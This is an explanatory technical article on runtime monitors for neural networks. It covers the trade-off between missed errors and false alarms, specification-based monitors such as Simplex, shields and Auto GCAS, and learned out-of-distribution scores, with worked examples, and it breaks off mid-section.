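# Runtime monitors for neural networks: input alarms and the trade-off between safety and availability

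## What a runtime monitor is, and why one that always raises the alarm is safe but useless

A runtime monitor runs beside a neural network and decides, for each input, whether to raise an alarm. An alarm means that the rest of the system should not use the network's answer as it stands. Engineers build monitors for networks that detect pedestrians in camera images, find the runway during a landing or write text. These networks are usually right but give no reliable sign when they are wrong.

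A trained network f takes an input x, such as a photograph, and gives an answer f(x), such as the word "cat". The rule f uses to get from pixels to words was learned rather than written by a person. A training procedure adjusted a very large number of internal values until f gave the right answers on a collection of labelled examples, and f is usually right on similar photographs too. Sometimes it is wrong, and the wrong answer has the same form as a right one, often with a high confidence score. In their survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) give this over-confidence as the reason developers cannot use the raw scores to detect failures.

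The monitor is a second function, m, and the network and its monitor together make up the monitored network. When m(x) is 0, the system acts on the network's answer, f(x). When m(x) is 1, the monitor raises the alarm and rejects the input, and the system turns to a fallback. For example, a car brakes or returns control to its driver, or a robot switches to a simpler controller. This kind of monitor can only block an answer, not repair it, and it has to do so without access to the correct answer, since a system that had the correct answer would not need f.

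A monitor can miss an error, letting a wrong answer through, or raise a false alarm on an input that the network would have handled correctly. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) ties these mistakes to two properties of the whole system. Missed errors reduce safety, meaning the absence of hazardous situations, while false alarms reduce availability, meaning the system's ability to do its job. The match is rough, because some wrong answers do more harm than others. A car that mistakes a tree for a street lamp will probably drive on as before, but one that overlooks a pedestrian may kill someone. The formal measures of safety and availability can account for that difference. Simple counting treats all errors alike, but it is enough to show how the trade-off works.

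### A thousand inputs

Suppose a network receives 1,000 inputs and gets 50 of them wrong. Its monitor raises 120 alarms, 40 on wrong answers and 80 on correct ones. The system discards those 120 answers and uses the other 880, of which 10 are wrong. The error rate among the answers it uses drops from 5% to 1.1%, but it loses 80 correct answers, two for every error caught.

Here is the same network with other monitors beside it:

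| Monitor | Alarms | Missed errors | False alarms | Answers used | Wrong among those used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never-alarm | 0 | 50 | 0 | 1,000 | 5% |
| 120 alarms at random (on average) | 120 | 44 | 114 | 880 | 5% |
| The monitor above | 120 | 10 | 80 | 880 | 1.1% |
| Perfect | 50 | 0 | 0 | 950 | 0% |
| Always-alarm | 1,000 | 0 | 950 | 0 | no answers used |

The never-alarm monitor has no effect on the network's output. The always-alarm monitor removes every error, but it also removes all 950 correct answers, so the system always runs on its fallback. A delivery robot with this monitor wouldn't hit anyone, but it would never make a delivery.

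The table includes the random monitor to show that a drop in missed errors can be misleading. This monitor cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, yet it cuts missed errors from 50 to 44 because it rejects 12% of all answers. Any monitor that raises more alarms will tend to miss fewer errors. The error rate among the answers that pass shows whether a monitor picks out errors better than chance, and the random monitor leaves that rate unchanged.

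Whether 80 false alarms in 1,000 inputs are acceptable depends on the application. They may be tolerable if a person has time to check each rejected input. At the same rate, a car camera that delivers ten images a second would produce about eight false alarms every ten seconds, and passengers would not accept a car that braked for each of them.

The ten missed errors are 1.1% of the answers used but 20% of the errors the network made, so the miss rate depends on which total one divides by. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), which deals with large language models, the networks behind chatbots, uses the second measure. It defines missed detection risk as the probability that no alarm comes when the text is unsafe, and false alarm risk as the probability of an alarm when the text is safe. If we treat the wrong answers in the example as unsafe text, these risks are 20% and 8.4% (80 of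 the 950 correct answers). A language model writes its text piece by piece, and the monitor checks a score at each step. One alarm at any step marks the whole text as unsafe, so a long, harmless answer has many steps at which a false alarm can occur.

### What the always-alarm monitor proves

A monitor that rejects everything sounds like a joke, but it has a serious place in the theory. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, start from a standard that engineers apply to conventional safety-critical software. They call it "possible perfection": roughly, the prospect that a program contains no fault that would ever make it fail. For conventional software this is hard but conceivable, since the engineers have a specification and can check the program against it. (The idea also has a mathematical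 form, which matters for what anyone can guarantee.)

They argue that a neural network is unlikely to meet that standard. It usually has no complete specification to check against, and the learning process is too complex to analyse instead. Failures are also easy to find, because attackers have many methods for making small changes to an input that turn a right answer into a wrong one. This makes it hard to keep hoping that a given network has no failures at all.

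They next add a monitor that checks every input and warns whenever the network might be wrong. If the monitor is so strict that every input triggers a warning, the monitored network is safe, "although the performance is bad". So a network that will never be perfect can still be part of a safe system. But safety alone is too weak a goal, because a monitor can achieve it by making the network useless.

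A monitor that always raises the alarm is no safer than unplugging the network, and it does not establish that a useful monitor exists between the two extremes. The argument still matters because the monitor has more room for error than the network. The network must give an answer, and any wrong answer is a failure, whereas the monitor can raise false alarms as often as availability allows. It can reject every doubtful case, and many that are not doubtful, and still let no error through.

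A monitor that raises the alarm exactly when the network is wrong is at least as hard to build as a network that never errs. Suppose a network sorts images into cats and dogs. With a perfect monitor, the system could switch to the other answer on every alarm and would always be right. The practical hope is a monitor that deliberately accepts more false alarms to miss fewer errors. The open question is how many false alarms it can raise before the system is no longer worth having.

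*Certified Control* (2021) argues that a conventional monitor for a self-driving car, with a simplified perception system of its own, cannot be verifiable, tolerant and sensitive at once. A verifiable monitor is one that engineers can establish works. A tolerant monitor steps in only when the planned action is a real risk, and a sensitive one keeps the car safe across a wide range of ordinary conditions. A monitor that always raises the alarm is as easy to verify and as sensitive as a monitor can be, but it is also the least tolerant. The paper concludes that conventional monitors are not sufficient to make a car safe, but it does not conclude that they are useless.

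The argument of Bensalem and colleagues also depends on the fallback being safe. "Reject everything" is safe only where doing without the network is safe. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) made this premise explicit in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, a study of software that watches another program and halts it or alters its actions. They require such a monitor to be sound, so that whatever comes out obeys the policy, and transparent, so that a program which already behaves well keeps its meaning. These requirements closely resemble safety and availability. They found that sound monitors can enforce every computer-checkable rule of the form "nothing bad ever happens" except one, the rule that every possible run violates, including the run in which the program does nothing. They exclude this rule by assuming that doing nothing is always allowed.

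The assumption that a safe fallback exists is harmless for much ordinary software, but it may be false for machines that move. *Safe-ROS* (2025), a safety architecture for robots, points out that a robot can stop in a hazardous place. Where no safe fallback exists, a monitor that always raises the alarm is neither safe nor useful.

### Written rules and learned rules

Monitors are older than neural networks and come from fault-tolerant engineering, which assumes that some faults will survive design and testing. Engineers therefore add a component that detects errors during operation and triggers a recovery. Ferreira and colleagues list several names for this component, including checker, safety bag, safety kernel and guardian agent. Designers keep it simple so that they can trust it more than the system it monitors.

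To build a traditional runtime monitor, engineers start with a safety specification, a written and checkable statement of what the system must never do or must always keep true. For example, a factory robot must not collide with a person. The engineers translate this into quantities the robot can measure and require that its braking distance stay shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle its laser detects. The monitor compares these two distances and needs no training data.

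This works badly when safety depends on what a camera image contains. A laser alone does not distinguish a pedestrian from a moving car, and a vehicle that made an emergency stop for every object would behave much like one whose monitor always raises the alarm. Raw pixels contain the distinction, but nobody can write it as a rule about pixel values, so developers derive the monitor from samples instead. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual arrangement, in which developers have no examples of unsafe inputs. They fit the monitor to the network's own training data, which serves as a description of normal inputs, and the monitor rejects any input that departs too far from it.

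The two families therefore offer different kinds of assurance. An alarm from a monitor built on a specification means that the system is breaking a rule or is about to, while an alarm from a monitor learned from samples is a prediction that the answer may be wrong. Bensalem and colleagues accept that some of these predictions will be mistaken, but ask that the mistakes be false alarms rather than missed errors. Like the network it guards, a learned monitor can also fail because it generalises from a limited set of examples to inputs that nobody has checked.

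### Three boundaries on one sheet of paper

Researchers have used at least three boundaries to define which inputs a network should not answer. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) combines them in a single picture. Its example is a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. We can think of every image the camera could deliver as a point on a large sheet of paper.

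The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of stated conditions under which the system is meant to work. For the runway detector, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and within ten degrees of level in roll, in clear daylight, with the whole runway in view. The ODD also sets further limits on the aircraft's path and attitude. A monitor can check many of these conditions from position and attitude sensors, without using the image.

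A smaller circle inside the big one contains the inputs that resemble the training data. Inputs inside the smaller circle are in-distribution, and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). A runway of an unusual colour, seen in perfect landing conditions, could be inside the ODD and still be OOD if the training images contained nothing like it. The smaller circle's boundary isn't specified in any document, and nobody can say exactly where it is.

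The model scope is the set of all inputs x for which f(x) is the correct answer. Everything outside it is out-of-model-scope (OMS). The model scope can be drawn as an irregular blot that covers most of the small circle and spreads past its edge in places. The blot is specific to one network, and retraining would change its shape. It has holes inside the small circle, where the network gets familiar-looking images wrong. Where it spreads beyond the circle, the network gives correct answers for images unlike any it was trained on. The perfect monitor in the table outputs 0 inside the blot and 1 outside it. Tracing the blot's whole outline would require the correct answer to every possible input.

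Drawing the circles as nested is partly a simplification. Developers are supposed to collect training data that represent the ODD, but when Dario and colleagues checked the 12,212 training images of a public runway dataset, only about 64% met the landing conditions they had written down, and they discarded the rest. The terminology is not settled either. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) calls an input out-of-model-scope when the network finds too few task-relevant features in it. This describes the network's internal workings, and its answer can still be correct.

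Dario and colleagues then built a monitor for each boundary and ran all three together on 2,212 synthetic images. Per 1,000 images, the network was wrong on 202, and the monitors raised 408 alarms, 97 on errors and 311 on images the network had handled correctly. Of the 592 answers left in use, 105 were wrong, so the error rate fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. Rejecting 408 images at random would have left about 120 wrong answers. The comparison is a little harsh, since some of the false alarms fell on images outside the landing conditions the system was meant to handle. The monitor that watched the network's internal values had a smaller share of false alarms, catching 40 errors with 66 false alarms, but on its own it missed 162 of the 202 errors. Dario and colleagues judge the resulting availability too low for safety-critical use.

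## Monitors written from an explicit safety specification

When engineers can state exactly what a system must never do, they can turn that rule into a monitor almost automatically, using a technique called runtime verification. Ordinary verification tries to prove that no possible run of the system breaks the rule, which is rarely feasible for a large neural network. Runtime verification checks only the current run, one observation at a time, so it works the same way however complicated the network is.

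Take a rule for a car's emergency braking: whenever the perception system reports an obstacle within 30 metres, braking starts within 0.5 seconds.

### From a sentence to a state machine

Engineers first rewrite the sentence in a temporal logic, a notation that adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to plain true-or-false statements. Some temporal logics also allow time limits, and in one of these the rule becomes:

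always ( distance ≤ 30 m → within 0.5 s: brakes on )

The arrow means "if ... then". A computer can test both parts at any instant, by comparing two numbers for one and reading a switch for the other.

Software then translates the formula into a state machine, a small program that is always in one of a fixed number of states. This rule needs three states. The machine starts in Idle. When a report of 30 metres or less arrives and the brakes are off, it moves to Waiting and starts a clock. If the brakes come on, it returns to Idle. If the clock passes 0.5 seconds first, it moves to Violated and stays there. One clock is enough even if more reports arrive during Waiting, because the first report has the earliest deadline and braking by then meets the deadlines for all of them.

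The last step is to feed the machine observations. Suppose the car travels at 20 metres per second, a reading arrives every 0.1 seconds, and the network controlling the car never brakes:

| Time | Reported distance | Brakes | State (clock) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 32 m | off | Idle | no violation so far |
| 0.2 s | 30 m | off | Waiting (0.0 s) | no violation so far |
| 0.5 s | 24 m | off | Waiting (0.3 s) | no violation so far |
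| 0.7 s | 20 m | off | Waiting (0.5 s) | no violation so far |
| 0.8 s | 18 m | off | Violated | violation |

A violation is final. "No violation so far" never becomes "the rule holds", because "always" includes the future.

The alarm in the last row comes too late, because a car that can slow by 8 metres per second every second needs 25 metres to stop from this speed and has only 18. Even a car that braked at 0.7 seconds would have obeyed the rule and still hit the obstacle. The state machine applied the rule correctly, but the rule was wrong for this speed. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial on monitors that can override a controller, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) quote a description of specification as "difficult, unglamorous, and arguably the biggest bottleneck" in checking autonomous systems.

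### Raising the alarm while there is still time

To fix this, the monitor has to look ahead. Hobbs and colleagues separate the states that obey the rule now from the states in which the system can go on obeying it. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything yet, so it belongs to the first set, but it no longer belongs to the second, the safe set. If d is the distance to the obstacle, v the speed and a the strongest deceleration the brakes can deliver, the car is in the safe set when

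v² ≤ 2ad

At 20 metres per second the boundary lies at 25 metres. The car covers 2 metres between readings, so the monitor should raise the alarm at about 27 metres, while the brakes can still stop the car.

Once the system is inside the safe set, the fallback must be able to keep it there indefinitely. Few systems have a safe set with such a simple formula. Engineers can compute one in advance, but the methods work poorly for systems with many state variables and often produce a set much smaller than the largest possible one. Too small a set reduces availability, because the monitor rejects states from which the system could easily have recovered. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the fallback from the current state at every step and check that the simulated path breaks no rule and ends somewhere the system can stay, such as a car at rest or an aircraft circling at a safe height. This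 needs less preparation, but it relies on an accurate forecast, and long forecasts are more sensitive to noise.

Both methods need the system's current state, which sensors often measure only in part. *Run-Time Safety Monitoring of Neural-Network-Enabled Dynamical Systems* (Xiang, 2021) presents a method that computes lower and upper bounds on each quantity in the state, even when a neural network influences how the system moves. The method passes ranges through the network by treating positive and negative weights separately. For example, if a unit computes 2x − 3y, with x between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 1, the smallest x and largest y give the lowest result, −1, while the largest x and smallest y give the highest, 4. Repeating this through all the layers bounds the network's output, and the method uses sensor readings to correct the bounds as the system runs. A monitor can then test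 the worst value in the range against the rule.

Such bounds can be correct but useless if the gap between them keeps growing. The worst value they allow will eventually break any rule, and the monitor will then always raise an alarm. Xiang therefore adds conditions that stop the gap from growing without limit.

### Switching controllers and replacing actions

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001, applies this kind of monitor to a controller that nobody can verify. It adds a simple, verified controller and a decision module that switches between the two. The module lets the unverified controller run while the system is well inside the safe set, and switches to the verified one before the system can leave that set.

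The safety argument doesn't depend on how the unverified controller works, so the controller can be a neural network. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the argument doesn't get harder as the controller grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat it after every change. In Neural Simplex, which Phan and colleagues proposed in 2020, the system also retrains the network after a takeover and can later return control to it.

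The argument depends on the model of the vehicle. On a wet or icy road where the brakes slow the vehicle at 3 metres per second squared instead of 8, the boundary at 20 metres per second moves from 25 metres to 67. A monitor that still uses the dry-road figure would raise the alarm far too late.

Shielding works on single actions, whereas Simplex takes control away for a stretch of time. Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shielding in 2018 for reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. An algorithm uses a temporal-logic rule and a simplified model of the surroundings to work out in advance which actions could make a violation of the rule unavoidable. The shield then either gives the network a list of safe actions to choose from, or lets it choose and replaces only unsafe choices. A shield can also operate during training, when the network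 is most likely to try something dangerous. The usual alternative, subtracting reward for unsafe behaviour, discourages such behaviour but doesn't rule it out.

For commands on a continuous scale, such as brake pressure, the monitor can make a smaller correction. Hobbs and colleagues describe a filter that solves a small optimisation problem at every step: among all commands that keep the system safe, find the one closest to what the controller asked for. In the car example, let h = 2ad − v², the margin by which the car satisfies the braking inequality. The filter does not let h shrink faster than some multiple k of its current value, which caps the acceleration u at

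u ≤ kh/(2v) − a

With k set to 2 per second and the speed at 20 metres per second, the cap has no practical effect at 50 metres from the obstacle. At 35 metres the car may hold its speed but not accelerate. At 30 metres it must brake at half strength, and at 25 metres at full strength. If the network already brakes that hard, its command passes unchanged. Passengers would notice this gradual braking much less than a sudden full stop. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies filters of this family to the VISTA F-16, a crewed research jet.

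### Ruling out the car that always brakes

A parked car satisfies every inequality above, so designers rule out this solution by adding a second requirement, usually called minimal interference. Hobbs and colleagues include it in their definition, which requires the monitor to keep the system safe and, as far as safety allows, keep the actual command close to the desired one. They suggest measuring interference by how long the fallback is in control, how much the monitor changes each command, and how large the safe set is.

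The same requirement appears in work on driving with unreliable cameras. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) try to keep a simulated car safe when its networks misjudge the lane or the distance to the car ahead. They call "always brake and stop" a trivial solution and add a soft requirement of minimal invasiveness to exclude it.

Their method makes the car act on the riskiest plausible situation. They recorded about 5,000 pairs of network outputs and true situations across 20 weather settings, then trained a second network on these pairs to take an output and return a set of true situations that could have produced it. While driving, the system picks the riskiest situation in the set, such as the shortest plausible gap to the car ahead, and passes it to the ordinary controller. If every situation in the set is harmless, the car's behavior changes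 little. Unlike a monitor that only accepts or rejects outputs, this system replaces the output and keeps driving.

Miao and colleagues tested 54 scenarios that combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. The car was safe in all 54 with perfect perception, but with the real networks it was safe in only nine, all in clear weather. The correction kept those nine safe and made 33 of the other 45 safe. In those 33, the car took on average 2.8% longer to finish than with perfect perception, so the added safety did not come from driving much more slowly.

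The remaining 12 scenarios stayed unsafe because the true situation at some point fell outside the predicted set. On held-out data, the set contained the true situation 91.2% of the time, but the safety proof assumes 100%. Nine of the 12 failures involved the same steering controller, and another controller had none, so the success rate depends on the controller as well as on perception. The researchers chose the bad weather to make the networks fail, so the 73% rescue rate does not predict the rate on ordinary roads.

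### A fielded monitor: the aircraft that pulls up by itself

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has done this job in American fighter jets since 2014. The unverified controller is a human pilot, who may faint in a tight turn or lose track of which way is up. The system continuously simulates one fixed escape manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and pulling up at five times the force of gravity, and compares the simulated path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the computer flies the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

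The collision-avoidance system's requirements have a fixed order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order, with collision prevention last, was critical to the system's acceptance. The first two requirements mean that the system must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, and that the pilot must be able to switch it off. Shapiro adds in *Point of Recovery*, an article in the US Air Force's magazine, that pilots must still be able to fly low, fight and keep close formation with the system running.

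Engineers had to express "do not interfere" as a number before they could test it. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they felt they had to. The engineers measured how much longer each pilot could have waited before a recovery would only just scrape the ground. From the results they set a limit of 1.5 seconds. An automatic manoeuvre that starts with less time than that to spare counts as nuisance-free, because an alert pilot would already have acted. Pilots can also choose a setting with smaller safety buffers for low flying, but it gives less protection.

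The engineers were so strict about false alarms because pilots might otherwise turn the system off and lose its protection against crashes. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead them to do so. Giving pilots more authority was also risky. According to NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre, an early test team let pilots override the manoeuvre at any time, then found that 0.3 seconds of override in the wrong direction could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of height.

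Shapiro reports that testing that ended in 2010 produced 1,670 automatic pull-ups in 103 flights without a failure. In service, the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The manufacturer Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* page lists 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved, and EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s. The counts differ mainly because they end at different dates. Lockheed Martin gives no count of unnecessary pull-ups in service, so the public evidence that the system rarely interferes with pilots comes from its design limit and from test pilots.

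### No formula for a pedestrian

Auto GCAS works partly because the terrain is already mapped. Its rule compares the aircraft's position with that map, and neither input comes from a neural network. Even these inputs need checking, since a faulty navigation unit could make the computer roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore does not activate when a component it relies on has failed.

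Maps do not show pedestrians. The braking rule at the start of this section applies when "the perception system reports an obstacle", so if the network overlooks a pedestrian, the state machine stays in Idle and its verdict is "no violation so far" even as the car hits the pedestrian. Engineers want the rule to apply "whenever a pedestrian is within 30 metres", but nobody can write that condition in terms of pixels.

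Most specifications for perception networks have the wrong form for a monitor. Bensalem and colleagues note that for object detection, a limit on the error rate is fairly easy to write. Such a limit applies to thousands of images together, so a monitor cannot use it to check whether the network's answer for a single image is wrong.

### What can still be specified around perception

Engineers can still write rules that a correct network would normally satisfy. A violation is evidence of a mistake, but satisfying the rule does little to show that the network is correct.

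Some of these rules don't use the image, such as the sensor checks on the runway detector's ODD. They catch use outside the agreed conditions, but not mistakes the detector makes within them.

Other rules rely on the world changing gradually. Timed Quality Temporal Logic, which Dokhanchi and colleagues proposed in 2018, extends temporal logic to the objects that a network reports in a video and its confidence in each. A rule might require that a cyclist reported with confidence above 0.7 still appear as a cyclist, with confidence above 0.6, in the next five frames. Kang and colleagues' model assertions make similar checks with short pieces of ordinary code, for example by flagging an object that briefly disappears and then returns. Neither method requires the correct answer, but neither raises an alarm if the network misses the same cyclist in every frame, because its output is consistent.

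A monitor can also compare two outputs of the same network. Some recent driving models output both a planned path and a short explanation for it, such as "change lane left because the car ahead is slow". Yu, Feng and Elbaum (*Drive the Thoughts*, 2026) treated the explanation as a specification for the path. They manually examined 150 pairs of explanations and paths from NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 and judged a third of the explanations unreliable, mostly because they described things the cameras did not show. Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 did not match the planned path.

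Mismatched paths were unsafe more often than matched ones (seven of 26, against two of 74). But even a perfect mismatch detector would have raised 26 alarms, 19 of them on safe paths, and missed two of the nine unsafe paths. The automatic monitors that Yu and colleagues built, which use language models as judges, were less accurate. The best version scored between 0.65 and 0.82, depending on the judge, on a scale where 1 means that it caught every mismatch and flagged nothing else. People had also removed the unreliable explanations beforehand, a step that a car on the road would have to automate.

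The most general of these rules requires similar inputs to receive similar outputs. Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, define it with two distances. For inputs x and x′ and a network D:

if distance(x, x′) ≤ ε, then distance(D(x), D(x′)) ≤ δ

The designer chooses ε and δ. For photographs, the first distance can compare pixels, or content as measured by another network. For loan applications, it can compare the applicants' records, and the rule then tests whether similar people receive similar treatment.

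Nobody can check all possible pairs of inputs to a large network, so the tool Clemont checks the pairs that occur in use. It stores every past decision. When a new one arrives, it searches for earlier inputs within ε of the new input whose outputs differ by more than δ. If it finds any, it raises an alarm and shows them to a person. The network can be a black box. The search takes the most time. With images of about 150,000 values and a network of more than 350 million parameters, each decision takes from a fraction of a second to a few seconds, which is fast enough for loan applications but too slow for many driving decisions.

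Gupta and colleagues ran the monitors on standard image and fairness benchmarks, with some images deliberately altered. They found violations in nearly every case, even in networks trained to resist such alterations, though that training reduced the number of violations. By design, the monitors never misreport whether two stored decisions break the rule. But a broken rule does not always mean a wrong answer, because two nearly identical images can fall on either side of a real boundary between categories. If one answer is wrong, the monitors cannot identify which, and they raise no alarm if the network makes the same mistake on both images.

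When they compared images by content, the violation rate usually fell as they damaged the images more severely. They suggest this is probably because heavy damage pushes an image more than ε away from the original, where the rule no longer applies. A monitor built on this rule can therefore raise fewer alarms as its camera gets worse.

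## Monitors learned from samples: turning training data into a warning score

When engineers cannot write a rule, they can build a monitor from sample inputs. This learned monitor gives each input a score that should be higher when the network is more likely to be wrong.

Developers first choose a quantity they can compute for any input, such as the image's brightness or the network's confidence. They compute it for the samples to find out which values are normal, then fix a threshold τ. In operation, the monitor computes the score s(x) of each new input and raises the alarm when

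s(x) > τ

Benchmarks often set τ so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, as *MM++* (2026) does, although a real system may need a different value. Moving the threshold trades missed errors against false alarms, but it cannot repair a bad ranking. If a wrong answer scores lower than a right one, no threshold rejects the wrong answer and keeps the right one. Researchers therefore often compare scores by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. (For monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs, the comparison is between unfamiliar and familiar inputs instead.)

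The monitor cannot measure whether the network's answer is correct, so it uses the score instead. Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues call such a quantity a surrogate in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*. They argue that a surrogate makes the monitor easier to test than the network, because developers can deliberately damage some images and check that the alarm comes on. That test shows that the monitor detects damage, which is not quite the same as detecting errors.

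Samples also cover rare cases poorly. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a rare traffic sign that appears in only a few training images. The network may never have learned the sign, and a monitor built from the same images has little basis for judging it.

### Scores from the input alone

The simplest monitors don't use the network at all. For their runway detector, Dario and colleagues computed four properties of each image: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. They fitted a curve to the training values of each property and marked off the extreme ends. The monitor raises the alarm if any property of an image falls in an extreme range.

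Per 1,000 ordinary test images, this monitor caught 41 of the network's 202 errors and raised 150 false alarms. The same number of alarms raised at random would have caught about 39 errors. Under moderate defocus blur, the monitor raised an alarm on every image, so per 1,000 images it caught all 421 errors but also rejected the 579 images the network had handled correctly. Under moderate frosted-glass blur, it caught only 60 of 386 errors.

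These properties describe an image's appearance rather than its content. Ferreira and colleagues list an overturned truck among the scenes that can confuse a driving network, but a photograph of one can have ordinary brightness.

An autoencoder takes more of the content into account. It is a separate network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image, g(x), from that code. The score is the squared difference between the original and the copy:

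s(x) = ‖x − g(x)‖²

Developers train the autoencoder on familiar images, so it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. But some unfamiliar images are easy to rebuild, so a blank grey wall may give a small error even if no training image showed one. A familiar-looking image that the main network gets wrong also passes without an alarm, because the autoencoder has no information about that network. *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) applies reconstruction to the main network's internal values instead of pixels.

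### Scores from the output

A classifier's last step produces one raw number per class, called a logit. The softmax formula turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

In 2017 Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using the largest of these probabilities as a measure of confidence, which makes 1 − max p the risk score. Liu and colleagues proposed the energy score in 2020:

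E(x) = −log Σ_j exp(z_j)

Softmax depends only on the differences between the logits, whereas energy also depends on how large they are. Suppose a network sorts images into cats, dogs and birds, and the alarm threshold is 0.1 for the softmax score and −4 for energy. For a clear photograph of a dog, the logits are 1 for cat, 6 for dog and 0 for bird. Their exponentials are about 2.7, 403.4 and 1, which add up to 407.1. The probability of "dog" is 403.4/407.1, or 99.1%, so the softmax score is 0.009. The energy is −log 407.1, or −6.0. Three other images give the network more trouble:

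| Image | Logits (cat, dog, bird) | Answer | Softmax score | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear dog | 1, 6, 0 | dog (right) | 0.009 | −6.0 |
| Blurred cat | 2, 2.4, 1 | dog (wrong) | 0.478 | −3.1 |
| Truck | 1, −4, −5 | cat (wrong) | 0.009 | −1.0 |
| Dog that resembles a cat | 7, 2, 1 | cat (wrong) | 0.009 | −7.0 |

Both scores reject the blurred cat. Only energy rejects the truck, whose logits are all low even though the one for "cat" is much higher than the rest. The dog that resembles a cat passes both. Its softmax score equals that of the clear dog and its energy is lower, so any threshold strict enough to reject it would reject the clear dog too.

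Real networks make this kind of mistake. *ShiftGuard* (2026) examined a ten-class image classifier whose confidence averaged 98.1% on 1,000 images, although only 92.4% of its answers were right. Its two most common errors in testing were labelling dogs as cats and cats as dogs. A monitor can still work when the network is overconfident, as long as wrong answers tend to get higher warning scores than right ones, because developers can adjust the threshold.

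### Scores from internal features

Just before it computes the logits, a network represents the image as a list of several hundred or more numbers, its features φ(x). In 2018 Lee and colleagues proposed measuring how far these features lie from those of the training images. For each class c, developers average the training features to find a centre μ_c. They also compute a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary around their centres and which ones vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance to class c is

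d_c(x) = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

and the score is the smallest of these distances. The term Σ⁻¹ measures each deviation against the usual spread. If the features vary independently, a deviation of 2 adds only 0.25 to the distance where the standard deviation is 4, but adds 16 where it is 0.5.

This formula treats every class as a cloud of the same shape. The k-nearest-neighbour score (kNN), which Sun and colleagues introduced for this purpose in 2022, makes no such assumption. The monitor stores the features of the training images and uses the distance to the k-th closest one:

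s(x) = ‖φ(x) − φ₍ₖ₎‖

*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) found that the shape of the clouds differs between networks. Some are close to a bell curve, while others have many more values far from the center, so a single formula is unreliable.

Distance fails on the dog that resembles a cat if its features lie among those of real cats. It can also produce false alarms, because features may be unusual in ways that do not affect the answer. (Other monitors record which internal units are active, or the range of values each one takes.)

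### Scores from disagreement

Several networks may give different answers to a difficult input. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues popularised deep ensembles in 2017, in which developers train M copies of a network from different random starting points. A simple score is the share of copies that vote against the most popular answer:

s(x) = 1 − (votes for the most popular answer) / M

If five copies answer cat, cat, cat, dog and bird, the score is 0.4. Dropout sampling, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016, needs only one network. It runs the network repeatedly on the same input, switching off a random selection of internal units each time. A monitor can also make small changes to the input and check whether the answer changes.

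All of these methods miss an error when every run gives the same wrong answer. That can easily happen in an ensemble, since its members usually learn from the same images.

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested the version that changes the input. They slightly rotated, brightened and blurred each image, changed its contrast, added noise and compressed it. Their score combined the share of changes that left the answer unchanged with the average shift in confidence. Across 201 evaluations, it was worse than softmax confidence at detecting errors on clean images in every family of networks. For one group of standard image networks, its AUROC was 0.057 lower and it required 8 to 15 times as much computation.

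They also proved a bound that helps explain this. A change to the input can flip the answer only if the gap between the top two logits is at most √2 times the distance the change moves the logits. The blurred cat in the table has a gap of 0.4, so a movement of 0.3 may be enough. The dog that resembles a cat has a gap of 5, so no movement below 3.5 can flip it. The original output already contains this gap, so the extra runs add information only if the logits move further for wrong answers than for right answers with the same gap. On clean images, there was hardly any such difference. The extra runs helped on images corrupted by noise, but that gain did not carry over to kinds of damage not used for fitting.

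### Monitors trained on failures

Developers who have examples of the network's mistakes can train a second model to predict when the network will fail. The scores described so far don't need such examples.

Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, produced failures by damaging good images. They started with 4,110 images of speed-limit signs, on which their classifier was 98% accurate. They then added haze and blur at five strengths each, including zero, which gave 25 combinations and 102,750 images. The haze mixes every pixel x with a fixed colour C:

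x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC

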